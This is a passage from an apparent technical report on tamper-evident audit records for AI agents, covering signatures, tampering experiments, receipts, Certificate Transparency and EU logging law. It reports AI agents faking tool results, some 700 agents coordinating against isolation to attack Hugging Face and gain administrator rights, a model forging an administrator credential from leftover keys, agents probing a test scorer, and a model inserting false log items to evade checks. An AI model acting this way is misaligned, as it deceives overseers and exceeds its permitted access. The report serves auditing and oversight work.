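These timings exclude the time people spend approving changes. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates needs about 520 new certificates a year. He calls the computing time negligible because each certificate takes less than 100 microseconds, which adds up to at most about a twentieth of a second a year. But his design also requires a person or organisation to approve each change, and if a review takes five minutes, 520 of them take 43 hours. Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically or cover a range of tool versions. These would save most of that time, but nobody would then review each update, which was the reason for tying the certificate to the tools.

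Checking for revocation adds delay. Zhou's procedure ends by checking whether a certificate is still valid, but his timings don't include a network lookup. Fujie and Suzuki did not measure key lookups, revocation checks or proof that the holder owns the credential. They estimate that these steps would take 10 to 1,000 times as long as the difference between the fastest and slowest formats, or roughly 3 to 270 milliseconds on their cloud machine. That would make the choice of format irrelevant to speed. B could avoid most of the delay by downloading a revocation list once an hour, but it might then accept an order up to an hour after A had withdrawn the agent's authority.

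A firm needs far more storage if it keeps the full text behind its hashes. An agent that logs one event a second produces about 16 gigabytes of Flight Recorder entries a year, at 512 bytes each. If each event also had a 100-kilobyte prompt, the prompts would take up about 3 terabytes a year. Agents often resend the whole conversation at every step, so a firm can save much of that space by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash. It should also keep a second copy on another machine.

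### Signatures for records that must last

Quantum-resistant signatures are much larger than those in common use now. Ed25519, the scheme Zhou uses, has 64-byte signatures and 32-byte public keys. NIST approved two quantum-resistant signature standards in 2024, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. The smallest version of ML-DSA has 2,420-byte signatures and 1,312-byte public keys, and the smallest SLH-DSA signatures are 7,856 bytes.

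The signature scheme's effect on a ledger's size depends on how many signatures each record carries. Zhou reports about 250 bytes per ledger entry, which looks too low for the records he describes. Five 32-byte hashes and two Ed25519 signatures already take 288 bytes, not counting the agents' names and the time. Replacing the Ed25519 signatures with the smallest ML-DSA signatures would increase this to 5,000 bytes, so a million records would grow from about 0.3 gigabytes to 5 gigabytes.

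Delegation chains grow too, because a checker needs a signature and a public key for every step. For five steps, these take up 480 bytes with Ed25519 and nearly 19 kilobytes with ML-DSA. The larger size is easy to send once, but it adds up if an agent attaches the whole chain to every request. The receiving firm could keep a copy so that the agent can send only the chain's hash.

Firms can avoid most of the growth in their own logs by signing one Merkle root per batch instead of every entry. One ML-DSA signature for a batch of 100 entries adds about 24 bytes per entry, less than a single hash. Messages between firms still need their own signatures, because A must be able to prove what B offered even if B never closes the batch. Signing each of the five records in the parts order would add about 12 kilobytes.

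## Tampering experiments: what the records caught and missed

Several teams have tested audit tools by deliberately falsifying records and counting how many falsehoods the checks find. In two of these experiments, the results differed because the testers made their changes at different times. In one, they changed entries that a hash-linked log had already hashed, and the log exposed every change. In the other, the harness hashed records that were false from the start, so the hash chain verified for all 28 falsified records.

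### Changes made after hashing

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a Flight Recorder log of 10,000 artificial events by editing, deleting and reordering entries and by forking the log. They tried each attack at ten positions, eight of them spread evenly through the log and the other two at its last two entries. They repeated this for each version of the recorder they had timed.

| Version | Edits caught | Deletions caught | Reorderings caught | Forks caught |
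|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With roots on a blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No version raised a false alarm. The chain missed edits and deletions only in the last entry, which it leaves unprotected but the Merkle trees cover. Because a forked log looks consistent on its own, the team tested for forks by writing a second history with a separate recorder and comparing its roots with those the original had posted to the blockchain. The roots differed for every forked batch.

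An intruder who understood the design would always edit the last entry, whereas someone editing an entry at random would pick it only once in 10,000 tries, so the 90 per cent is not a detection rate.

These results were largely predictable from the design, because changing an entry almost certainly changes its hash. The test is still useful for finding programming errors, such as a checker that skips the final entry, but it doesn't cover an intruder who adapts. The testers evidently left the later hashes unchanged. An intruder who controlled the machine could rebuild the chain and the local Merkle trees, and then only outside copies could expose the change.

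The log's length also helped, because its 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches of 100 and left no batch open at the end. In a log of 10,050 events, the last 50 would have had no root yet, and the checks would probably have missed a change to the final event.

### Finding the right entry

The same team tested whether investigators could find what they needed. They planted failures in three artificial scenarios and compared a text search of the plain log with lookups in the structured fields. In one scenario, a hidden instruction in a document led an agent to run a destructive command. When the team asked which safety rule had checked the command, the text search returned 79 entries, one of them correct, for a precision (the share of results that are correct) of 0.013. A lookup by rule returned only the correct entry, for a precision of 1.0. When the team asked whether another agent had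 delegated the command, the text search returned 13 entries, one of them correct, for a precision of 0.077. The structured lookup again had a precision of 1.0.

This gain comes from the structured fields. The version that had them but no hashes also scored 1.0, and an ordinary database with the same columns should do equally well. Firm A can find every offer at 12 euros more easily if the price has its own field, whether or not the entry is hashed. The comparison also favours the recorder because its designers planted the failures and chose the questions. In addition, a real investigator with 79 results would refine the search. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn against generalising from the comparison.

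Cryptography made a difference only in the scenario of a dispute between two organisations. Every version of the log contained the answer, but only the anchored one let a neutral outsider check that answer without trusting one side's key or server.

### False entries from the harness itself

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a harness for coding agents. In 28 runs, they made aider falsify the record before it was hashed. In 14 of these, aider left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still verified in all 28 runs.

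The team then checked each record against its outside ledger in both directions and found all 14 omissions and all 14 inventions. Zhao, who cites the experiment, also reports that the chain caught none of the 28 and the outside ledger caught them all.

The chain's zero and the Flight Recorder's 100 per cent were both predictable. How well the comparison would work on unfamiliar records was less predictable, because harnesses reformat text and add messages, which can look like tampering. Dai and colleagues therefore copied genuine records and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. They refined the alterations until a strong AI model that saw both versions could no longer identify the altered one significantly more often than chance.

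| Records | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged as containing false items |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with Claude Sonnet 5, with the original to compare | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 or 37 of 115, depending on the exemptions |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

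Most of the misses among the Claude runs came from one record format, which the team had searched only for omissions. The DeepSeek runs have two false-alarm figures because the software needs exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, and the team used two sets of them. The software flagged 37 clean records with the exemptions the team had planned and one with the full list, but the team had written part of that list after reading these records.

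The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence because the team fixed every rule and exemption before the records existed. The rules were also strict enough to flag mismatched records. When the team compared clean records with the ledger from the wrong run, the software flagged all 199.

The search for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 clean GPT-5.5 records, and these gaps were real. SWE-agent, another harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but it logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of its 28 runs, the records lacked calls that the model had made, so the search seems to have missed a few. This is the most persuasive result in the study, because nobody planted the fault. The records looked orderly, and a hash chain over them would have verified.

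Dai and colleagues had AI models examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and quote the relevant lines. They found no framework that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that runs the agent. Three keep an append-only log, but that same software writes it, and the other thirteen keep no such log. A model from a second vendor also found no independently checkable record. Human reviewers checked other properties but not this one.

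### Attempts to defeat the outside ledger

Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the comparison rules and the ledger, and asked it to add one false item to each of 50 records without the software detecting it. It succeeded 35 times, always by duplicating genuine text from the same record. In a trade, a second copy of A's acceptance could make one order look like two. The team then changed the rule so that each item in the ledger could account for only one item in the record. Even with information about the change, the model failed in all 50 attempts of a second round. However, the stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records in one format.

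A harness can also deceive the model. In 14 further runs, the harness changed any failing test results to passes before they reached the model or the record, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic also contained the false results. The change could still be detected because the ledger separately logs each process's exit code, which indicates success or failure. This check caught the tampering in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, and it produced no false alarms in 14 honest runs. But the exit code wouldn't help if B's harness changed a price from 12 to 14 in a tool's output, because the process would have succeeded either way.

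The model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs matched the ledger byte for byte and gave the same findings. The research team was the operator in this study and had no reason to falsify its ledger. In a real dispute, someone would have to persuade the provider to release its copies.

### What examiners noticed

Most auditors will have only the harness's record. Dai and colleagues tested whether three AI models and 20 people could spot alterations in such records by reading them carefully. Three people read each record.

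| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most tampering, but it also wrongly flagged two in five clean records. Missing replies were especially hard to notice. When the team asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 clean ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the same 14, but also 11 of 14 clean ones.

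Invented sentences were easier to spot, and Claude flagged all 14 when asked directly. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. An auditor who doesn't suspect the record may therefore repeat a false statement.

Giving the models the ledger as well as the record made little difference to how often they named the underlying fault. From the record alone, they named it in 74 to 91 per cent of the main runs, and adding the ledger changed those rates by at most two percentage points. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Claude's rate was six points lower with the ledger. The models did cite more material from outside the harness when they had the ledger, by 12 points for Claude and 5 for each of the others in the main runs. However, most of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words, and the ledger shows only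 that the agent said them, not that they are true.

Dai and colleagues never asked the examiners to look for alterations using the ledger. The study therefore supports comparing the two records mechanically, but it does not show whether a person or a model could find alterations by reading them side by side.

### False claims about tool results

An agent can misreport a result that its harness recorded correctly. Suppose A's buying agent calls a tool, which returns a stock of 500 parts at firm B, and the agent reports to the manager that there are none. In Basu's system, the harness signs a receipt for every tool call that includes the number of results and key facts from the output. Software then compares the agent's statements with the receipts. The AI model never has the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call it didn't make.

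Basu tested this on 1,800 invented agent answers in four languages, of which 1,200 contained a planted falsehood and 600 were clean. The software caught 91 per cent of the falsehoods and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the clean answers. The best alternative, a classifier that judged the answer's text, caught 68 per cent with 10 per cent false alarms. Asking the model twice and looking for differences caught 45 per cent.

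| Planted falsehood | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool's result | 82.3% |
| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

These figures are inconsistent. Each type had 200 cases, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is 87 per cent, not the reported 91. A single run over 200 cases would also produce rates in multiples of 0.5 per cent, and none of the six fits. Averaging over several runs could explain the decimals but not the gap between 87 and 91. The receipts still did much better than the alternatives, though their exact detection rate is uncertain.

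The experiment also didn't test the signatures, because nobody tried to forge a receipt. The software caught falsehoods by comparing the agent's answer with a record that the model didn't write, so an unsigned log that the model couldn't write to would have worked as well. As with the tags in Schneier and Kelsey's logs, anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. Such receipts can help firm A supervise its own agent, but they give firm B little reason to believe A. They also can't correct a faulty tool. Of the answers that the software labelled fully verified, 1.3 per cent were wrong, mostly because the tool had returned bad data.

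Another test of signed receipts is weaker evidence. Gupta (2025) reports in *Verifiability-First Agents* that receipts allowed a complete reconstruction of events in 85 per cent of test episodes, against 73 per cent with ordinary log monitoring. The paper's text and results table disagree on several other figures. Gupta writes that the system cut the time to detect a violation by 12.4 per cent compared with log monitoring, but the times in the table, 21.8 and 11.9 seconds, imply 45 per cent. The text also puts false alarms under 7 per cent, but the table gives 9 per cent.

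### Seven attacks on a working group of agents

Zhou staged seven attacks on the research assistant he had used to measure overhead. The assistant's agents called a real commercial model, and his system detected all seven attacks.

| Attack | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| An agent uses a tool that its certificate doesn't list | The tool list in the certificate |
| An agent runs a different model from the declared one | The model's name in the certificate |
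| An agent acts without a valid grant | The chain of certificates |
| Someone replaces a tool's code | The hash of the tool list |
| An agent delegates further than its limit allows | The limits in the certificate chain |
| Someone alters a record in the ledger | The hash chain |
| An agent returns an attacker's text instead of its model's output | Replay |

Of Zhou's attacks, only the altered ledger record tests the hash chain, and he altered that record after it was hashed. He never left an action out of the ledger, so the experiments did not test his assumption that the ledger's operator omits nothing.

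Zhou ran the same attacks against a system with no protection, one with OAuth (a common standard for granting access) and one with OpenTelemetry (a standard for tracing what software does), and scored each at 0 of 7. The comparison is less informative than it looks because two of the three systems had no ledger to alter, and neither standard is designed to track an agent's tools or limit how far it delegates.

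The detected attacks were also fairly blatant. When an agent with a certificate for Claude Sonnet 4 ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a comparison of model names revealed the substitution. If the agent had lied about the name, Zhou would have needed replay to detect it. In the replay scenario, the attacker's text scored 0.00 for similarity to the genuine output, against a pass mark of 0.85. An acceptance with only the price changed would have passed, because it scores about 0.97.

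A pass mark of 0.85 could also reject honest work, since Claude Sonnet 4's repeated outputs averaged 0.823 in Zhou's measurements. Zhou reports no false alarms in 90 clean runs, but the timings for those runs don't include replay, so the result probably covers only the certificate and ledger checks. Even for those checks, finding no false alarms in 90 runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.3 per cent.

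In a separate experiment, Zhou replaced three open models with versions trained to misbehave on certain inputs, then used replay to try to detect the substitution. The detection rate was at least 90 per cent in all 357 configurations. But the altered models' outputs scored only 0.057 for similarity to the originals, about half the 0.114 he had measured between different companies' models. The training had evidently changed even the models' ordinary answers so much that the substitutions were easy to detect. Zhou leaves open whether replay would detect subtler substitutions.

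The ledger gave no immediate protection against hidden instructions that reach an agent through a tool's output. Zhou used existing traces for those attacks and claims only that the ledger's hashes could help an investigator later find where the bad content entered.

### Untested conditions

None of these experiments involved a real dispute that a judge, arbitrator or insurer had to settle. Dai and colleagues studied agents doing coding tasks of at most seven minutes for a single operator. No test had two firms run their own harnesses and compare logs, so nobody knows how often honest logs would disagree because of retries, formats or clocks. SWE-agent's missing replies suggest that innocent mismatches could be common, and an auditor would have to tell them apart from fraud.

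Collusion is also largely untested. Zhou used automated tests of the code to check that two compromised agents can't combine their permissions to reach something neither could reach alone. He says these tests show that the algorithms are correct, not that they would resist real attackers. No team tested a case where two firms agree to sign the same false price, or where an operator's outside witness helps hide an omission.

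In each case the designers tested their own system, and there seems to be no independent replication. Other teams could repeat some of the tests, because Bindschaedler and colleagues have released their code and tampering scripts, and Dai and colleagues have released their records, ledgers and code. Dai and colleagues also registered their predictions in advance and disclosed the ones that failed, including 14 of the 59 predictions for the later experiments. This makes selective reporting less likely.

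Zhao's method for judging claims about agents is untested too, but he describes how to test it. Researchers would start with complete records that contain known violations, remove some fields, entries or outside records, and sign the shortened log again. They would then count how often auditors reach the right verdict, accuse an innocent party, or correctly conclude that the remaining records can't settle the claim.

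## Deployed systems and incident investigations

Certificate Transparency, the longest-running public use of hash-linked logs, records the certificates that identify websites. A certificate authority, which issues them, can tie a bank's name to a criminal's key by mistake or because an intruder has taken over the authority. The public logs let the bank find the false certificate. The IETF published the first specification in 2013, according to the Swiss network operator IPng (2025).

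### How browsers made logging compulsory

Public logs would have achieved little if certificate authorities could ignore them, so Certificate Transparency's designers wanted browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that doesn't appear in a log. Authorities would then have to log every certificate they issue (Stradling, 2021, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*).

Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring service Cert Spotter, describes the resulting rules in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). An authority sends each new certificate to several logs, and each log's operator returns a signed receipt promising to publish it. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks enough receipts. In 2021 Chrome and Apple required two to five, depending on the certificate's lifetime, and at least one had to come from a log that was still approved when the browser checked.

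Browsers enforce these rules. Certificate authorities have more than once got the receipts wrong and issued certificates that didn't work, according to SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023). In 2021 several hadn't noticed that Apple had raised the minimum number of receipts. Ayer notes in *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* (2025) that Chrome, Firefox and Edge stop enforcing the rules once the browser is 70 days out of date.

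Ayer, an experienced practitioner, writes that misissued certificates usually went unnoticed before the logs existed, and that the logs have since led to the removal of several untrustworthy authorities. This is Ayer's judgement rather than a count of cases, but none of the agent systems described so far has led to a comparably serious consequence.

A receipt is only the log operator's promise, so someone has to download the log and check that the operator kept it. Ayer and Google do this. Cloudflare, which published *Certificate Transparency for DigiCert Yeti2024 Log*, also monitors the logs.

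### One flipped bit

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter computed a root hash from the first 65,569,149 entries in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. It didn't match the root hash DigiCert had signed. Google's monitors and someone else running the same software also detected the problem.

Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. DigiCert reported that a single bit had changed before it signed the root. Ayer tested this explanation by flipping each of the 256 bits in the entry's correct hash, one at a time. One of the flips reproduced the signed root.

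DigiCert couldn't repair its Yeti2022 log because it couldn't feasibly find a certificate that matched the wrong hash. It also couldn't sign a corrected root, because monitors treat two different roots for the same number of entries as proof of tampering. These safeguards against dishonest operators also prevent honest corrections. Chrome's team found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault and retired the log from 21 July, as O'Brien (2021) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*.

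The failure didn't affect people browsing the web, because each certificate had receipts from other logs. Ayer counts seven earlier log failures, also without any effect on web users. Logs have failed for several reasons:

- In May 2020, DigiCert (2020) shut down a different log because a software flaw might have exposed its signing key.
- In October 2022, Chrome retired more of the Yeti logs after database failures, according to DeBlasio (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*.
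- Let's Encrypt, another certificate authority, found 370 corrupted entries among about 160 million in one of its logs. The incident report, *Oak 2022* (2022), describes how engineers retrieved the correct data for all 370 from a copy that Google kept.

In the parts order, a similar failure, such as a faulty memory chip, could make the root of firm B's log differ from the one B lodged with an outside party, and firm A might then accuse B of changing the price. A second copy of the entries, or a test like Ayer's, could distinguish a hardware fault from tampering. It would also be wise for the firms to lodge their roots in more than one place, so that a single failure doesn't leave years of deals with no outside root to check against.

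### What agents lack

Certificate Transparency works largely because a certificate is nearly useless until a browser accepts it, but an agent's email or database command takes effect whether or not anyone has logged it. A few browser makers can also set a rule for most of the web, while nobody has that power over agents. Firm B could refuse orders without a log receipt, although it might lose them to a competitor that doesn't require one. Payment companies are better placed to act as gatekeepers because they can block orders that need their approval.

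Certificates are also public by design, so anyone can check a log of them, whereas commercial offers are usually confidential. In the hotel bookings that Eberhardt and Habiba study, three competing hotels mustn't see each other's terms. Each hotel therefore shares a record only with the airline, and only the airline can see all three deals. Ayer compared every entry's contents with its hash in the Yeti 2022 certificate log, but no outsider could do that for these bookings.

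Certificate logs accept only certificates from trusted authorities because, as Ayer explains, someone could otherwise generate an unlimited number and flood the logs. An open log for agents would also need an admission rule, and might have to charge a fee or restrict its membership.

### Mandates and signed requests

Payment systems call a signed grant a mandate. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines mandates and how to check them. In the parts order, A's manager could sign a mandate for up to 6,500 euros, and the payment company would compare each charge with it. This check would block a charge of 7,000 euros but not an overcharge within the limit because, as Eberhardt and Habiba point out, a valid mandate doesn't show which version of the offer the agents accepted.

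An agent's software can also sign chosen parts of each web request it sends, such as the address, the time and a hash of the content. How useful the signature is as evidence depends on which parts it covers. If it covers only the address and the time, a seller can prove that a buyer's agent contacted its order page at 10:14, but not what the agent ordered. The seller must also keep the request exactly as it arrived, or nobody can check the signature later.

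At the Authenticate 2026 conference, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that credit card regulations currently protect buyers against fraudulent purchases by agents (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). A shopper with that protection needs a signed record less than firm A does, since A may pay B's invoice by bank transfer. Another speaker, Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov, warned that an agent can present a valid login credential without anyone having verified that its user wanted that particular action. His company sells biometric checks and so benefits from this argument, but the gap he describes is real. A mandate has the same gap if the agent can access the signing key.

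Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* covers tools that two other organisations have launched for the evidence around a payment. The American Arbitration Association introduced the Legal Context Protocol so that agents can find and verify the terms of a deal, the governing law and how disputes will be resolved. This would help A and B, since a signed offer is of little use until they know who will judge it. The identity company Proof launched x401, which lets a website request proof of who authorised an agent, and offers a live implementation. Both launches show that firms expect disputes over agents' deals, but neither organisation describes a dispute that its protocol has resolved.

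### A commercial gateway with a witness

Traefik Labs sells Traefik Hub, a gateway that controls calls to AI models, tools and other services. The company announced a set of features for agent records on 15 September 2026. One of them is a transparency log for the gateway's own records. It opened to early users on 14 September and became generally available on 30 September, according to Traefik Labs' *What's new in Traefik Hub* (2026).

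Traefik Labs' gateway puts hashes of its log lines in a Merkle tree and signs the root at regular intervals. An outside witness checks each new root against the last one it accepted, without seeing the log lines, which stay in the customer's storage. The records cover both allowed and refused calls, and they identify the agent and the person it acted for. *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance*, an announcement in Help Net Security, adds that a customer can put the witness under an auditor's control.

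An honest witness should stop an operator from secretly rewriting anything the witness has already accepted. The gateway can sign a new root about once a second, so the unprotected interval can be short. But the customer chooses the witness. If firm B picked a subsidiary, A would gain very little, so A should ask to name its own witness.

Traefik Labs recommends the feature for proving to an auditor that logs are "complete and unaltered". The design supports "unaltered" but not "complete", because the tree covers only the lines that the gateway hashed. Traefik Labs' *Logs and AccessLogs* describes settings that let an operator record only requests that return certain status codes or exceed a minimum duration, and drop fields such as the user's name. An auditor should find out whether any such filter ran before the hashing, because the tree would then have no record of the excluded requests.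 According to the announcement, customers need their other records to establish business outcomes, such as whether 500 parts left B's warehouse.

Another limit is that hashing a log preserves any false entries in it. Until the company fixed the fault on 21 October, one part of the gateway forwarded identity details supplied by the caller to the service behind it. A program could therefore have given another application's name, and the service might have recorded that name in its log.

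The announcement names no customer that has used these records in an audit or a dispute. No vendor, conference speaker or researcher cited so far reports a public case in which a cryptographic record of an agent's actions settled a dispute. Private cases may exist, since arbitration is often confidential.

### The records behind the Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is better evidence of what investigators need. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

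Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation. Signed web requests probably wouldn't have identified OpenAI sooner, because an agent breaking into a system has no reason to sign its requests.

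| Record | Who supplied it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries | OpenAI, which made the copy on 20 July | Messages sent elsewhere; possible edits before the copy |
| About 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' reasoning | OpenAI | Lost sections; no times for individual actions; some false tool results |
| Conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI's staff | Their knowledge of an investigation that was still under way |
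| About 17,600 actions rebuilt from a sandbox's logs | Hugging Face, in its own analysis | The agents' reasoning |

The investigators used the records in the first three rows. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of the fourth.

#### What OpenAI selected

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could ask for data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI decided which dates were in scope and could redact non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

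On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then 200 more. The company later estimated that this set contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these. They learned only then that some agents had faked tool results, which was one of their most important findings about the evidence.

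To test whether the larger set of agents was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, but no author for the last one. They conclude that agents in their set accounted for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. With one failure in 100, up to about 4.7 per cent of messages could have come from other agents, at 95 per cent confidence, so the sample supports 95 per cent but not much more. The sample also can't reveal agents that joined the attack without using the board.

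OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. If OpenAI had given an outside party a Merkle root of the transcripts as each batch of agents finished, the investigators could have checked this for themselves. If the root had also committed to the number of transcripts, they could have worked out how many they hadn't received, though they would still have needed OpenAI to provide the missing ones.

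#### Possible edits and missing times

Agents tried to edit or delete messages on the board, but Wijk and colleagues found no successful attempt. They think agents probably didn't alter the board significantly, but they can't rule it out. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI made its copy, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted the board.

An outside hash from 13 July, the end of the period under investigation, would have shown whether anyone changed the existing messages during the following week. But OpenAI didn't know about the message board at the time, so it would have had to anchor the whole storage system routinely. OpenAI says it erased an earlier board on 6 July when it replaced the system, and recovering those messages would have required a second copy rather than a hash.

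The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The investigators estimated those times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. This uncertainty made it hard in some cases to tell which agent had discovered a technique first. Ordinary timestamps would have solved this, and signed ones would have mattered only if someone suspected OpenAI of changing them.

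#### False tool results

At least 96 transcripts, over 7 per cent of the set, contained tool results that an agent had deliberately faked. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The investigators looked for subtler fakes but found only obvious small tests like this one. They acknowledge that skilful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

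A hash chain over the transcripts wouldn't have helped, because the results were false before anyone recorded them, as in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. Their remedy, a separate ledger backed by the model provider's copies, would have been weaker here because OpenAI was both provider and operator. Another organisation would have had to hold the second record, and the recording software would have had to run where the agents couldn't reach it.

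The signing keys would have needed the same protection. In a separate test, another OpenAI model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create an administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

#### Who read the transcripts, and what the agents wanted

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They noticed no lies, but aren't confident that they would have detected any. Signing the transcripts would not have made these reviews more reliable.

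Outsiders could compare OpenAI's data with the sandbox logs that Hugging Face analysed. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts support that date. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the answers to a test, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The reasoning is probably better evidence of motive than the actions, but every transcript that contained it came from OpenAI.

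## Laws, standards and consultations: the duty to log and the duty to erase

The EU's AI Act will soon require some firms to log what their AI systems do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can require the same firms to erase records about people. Neither law prescribes a cryptographic method, so firms have to find a log design that satisfies both.

### Article 12 and its dates

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help the provider (the firm that develops the system) and the deployer (the firm that uses it) notice risks and monitor its behaviour. The article doesn't mention signatures, hashes or copies held by outsiders, so a database that its owner can edit seems to satisfy the wording.

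The article lists required log contents in detail only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result, so much of their content is personal data.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Both articles allow other laws, particularly data protection law, to change that period. Six months may be too short for a commercial dispute. In Germany, most contract claims expire three years after the end of the year in which they arose. If firm A kept its logs for only six months and firm B claimed its missing 1,000 euros after two years, A would no longer have the logged offer at 12 euros.

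Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. Buying industrial parts falls into neither group, so Article 12 won't oblige A or B to log their agents' deal. It would apply if A used an agent to screen job applicants.

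### Two logging standards

The details of what to log will come mostly from technical standards. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging events in AI systems. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says that the standard describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model, and that firms should use it with a risk management system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the text had reached its final draft. ISO's listing that month showed it in the last production steps, which take up to seven weeks.

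The European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is further behind. It is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. In June 2026, the listing for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* showed that the draft had gone out for comment on 28 May 2026, although that stage was due in February 2025. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027.

The European standard could have more legal weight. If the European Commission accepts a standard as harmonised, regulators presume that a system built to it meets the matching duty in the Act. The draft didn't have that status in June 2026. If it appears on schedule, firms will have about six months to apply it before the first deadline. Another delay as long as the last one would push it past both deadlines.

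### The IETF's work on identity and audit records

These two standards deal with logging in AI systems generally. Two firms that want to compare logs also need a shared way to identify agents and match entries.

The Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) is an IETF proposal for identifying agents. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by one of AIMS's originators, argues that an agent is a workload, meaning a running program of the kind that existing identity standards already cover. The originators had noticed that new proposals for agents kept reinventing token formats and other basic parts. They concluded that the parts exist but that there is no agreed way to put them together. With AIMS, firm B could identify which program sent an order and what permission it carried, but B would still need a record of the price.

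A proposed IETF working group, AUDIT, would define a data model for audit records of what agents did and a way to pass context from one service to the next, for instance in the header of a web request. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, writes that logs, tracing tools and permission systems each capture part of an agent's behaviour, but that there is no standard way to join those parts across organisations.

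In the parts order, A's buying agent could attach a reference to its first request, and B's agent could repeat it in the offer and the delivery notice. The reference would then appear in both logs and replace the session number that MCP no longer supplies. Like the reference in Farley's receipts, it wouldn't show the price, so the records would still need hashes of the messages.

The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), the draft behind the proposal, adds hardware attestations and receipts from a transparency log. Its aim is to reconstruct "the full chain from user intent to execution". This is ambitious because a log can contain the instruction a manager typed but not what the manager intended. The chain would also have gaps wherever software failed to write a record.

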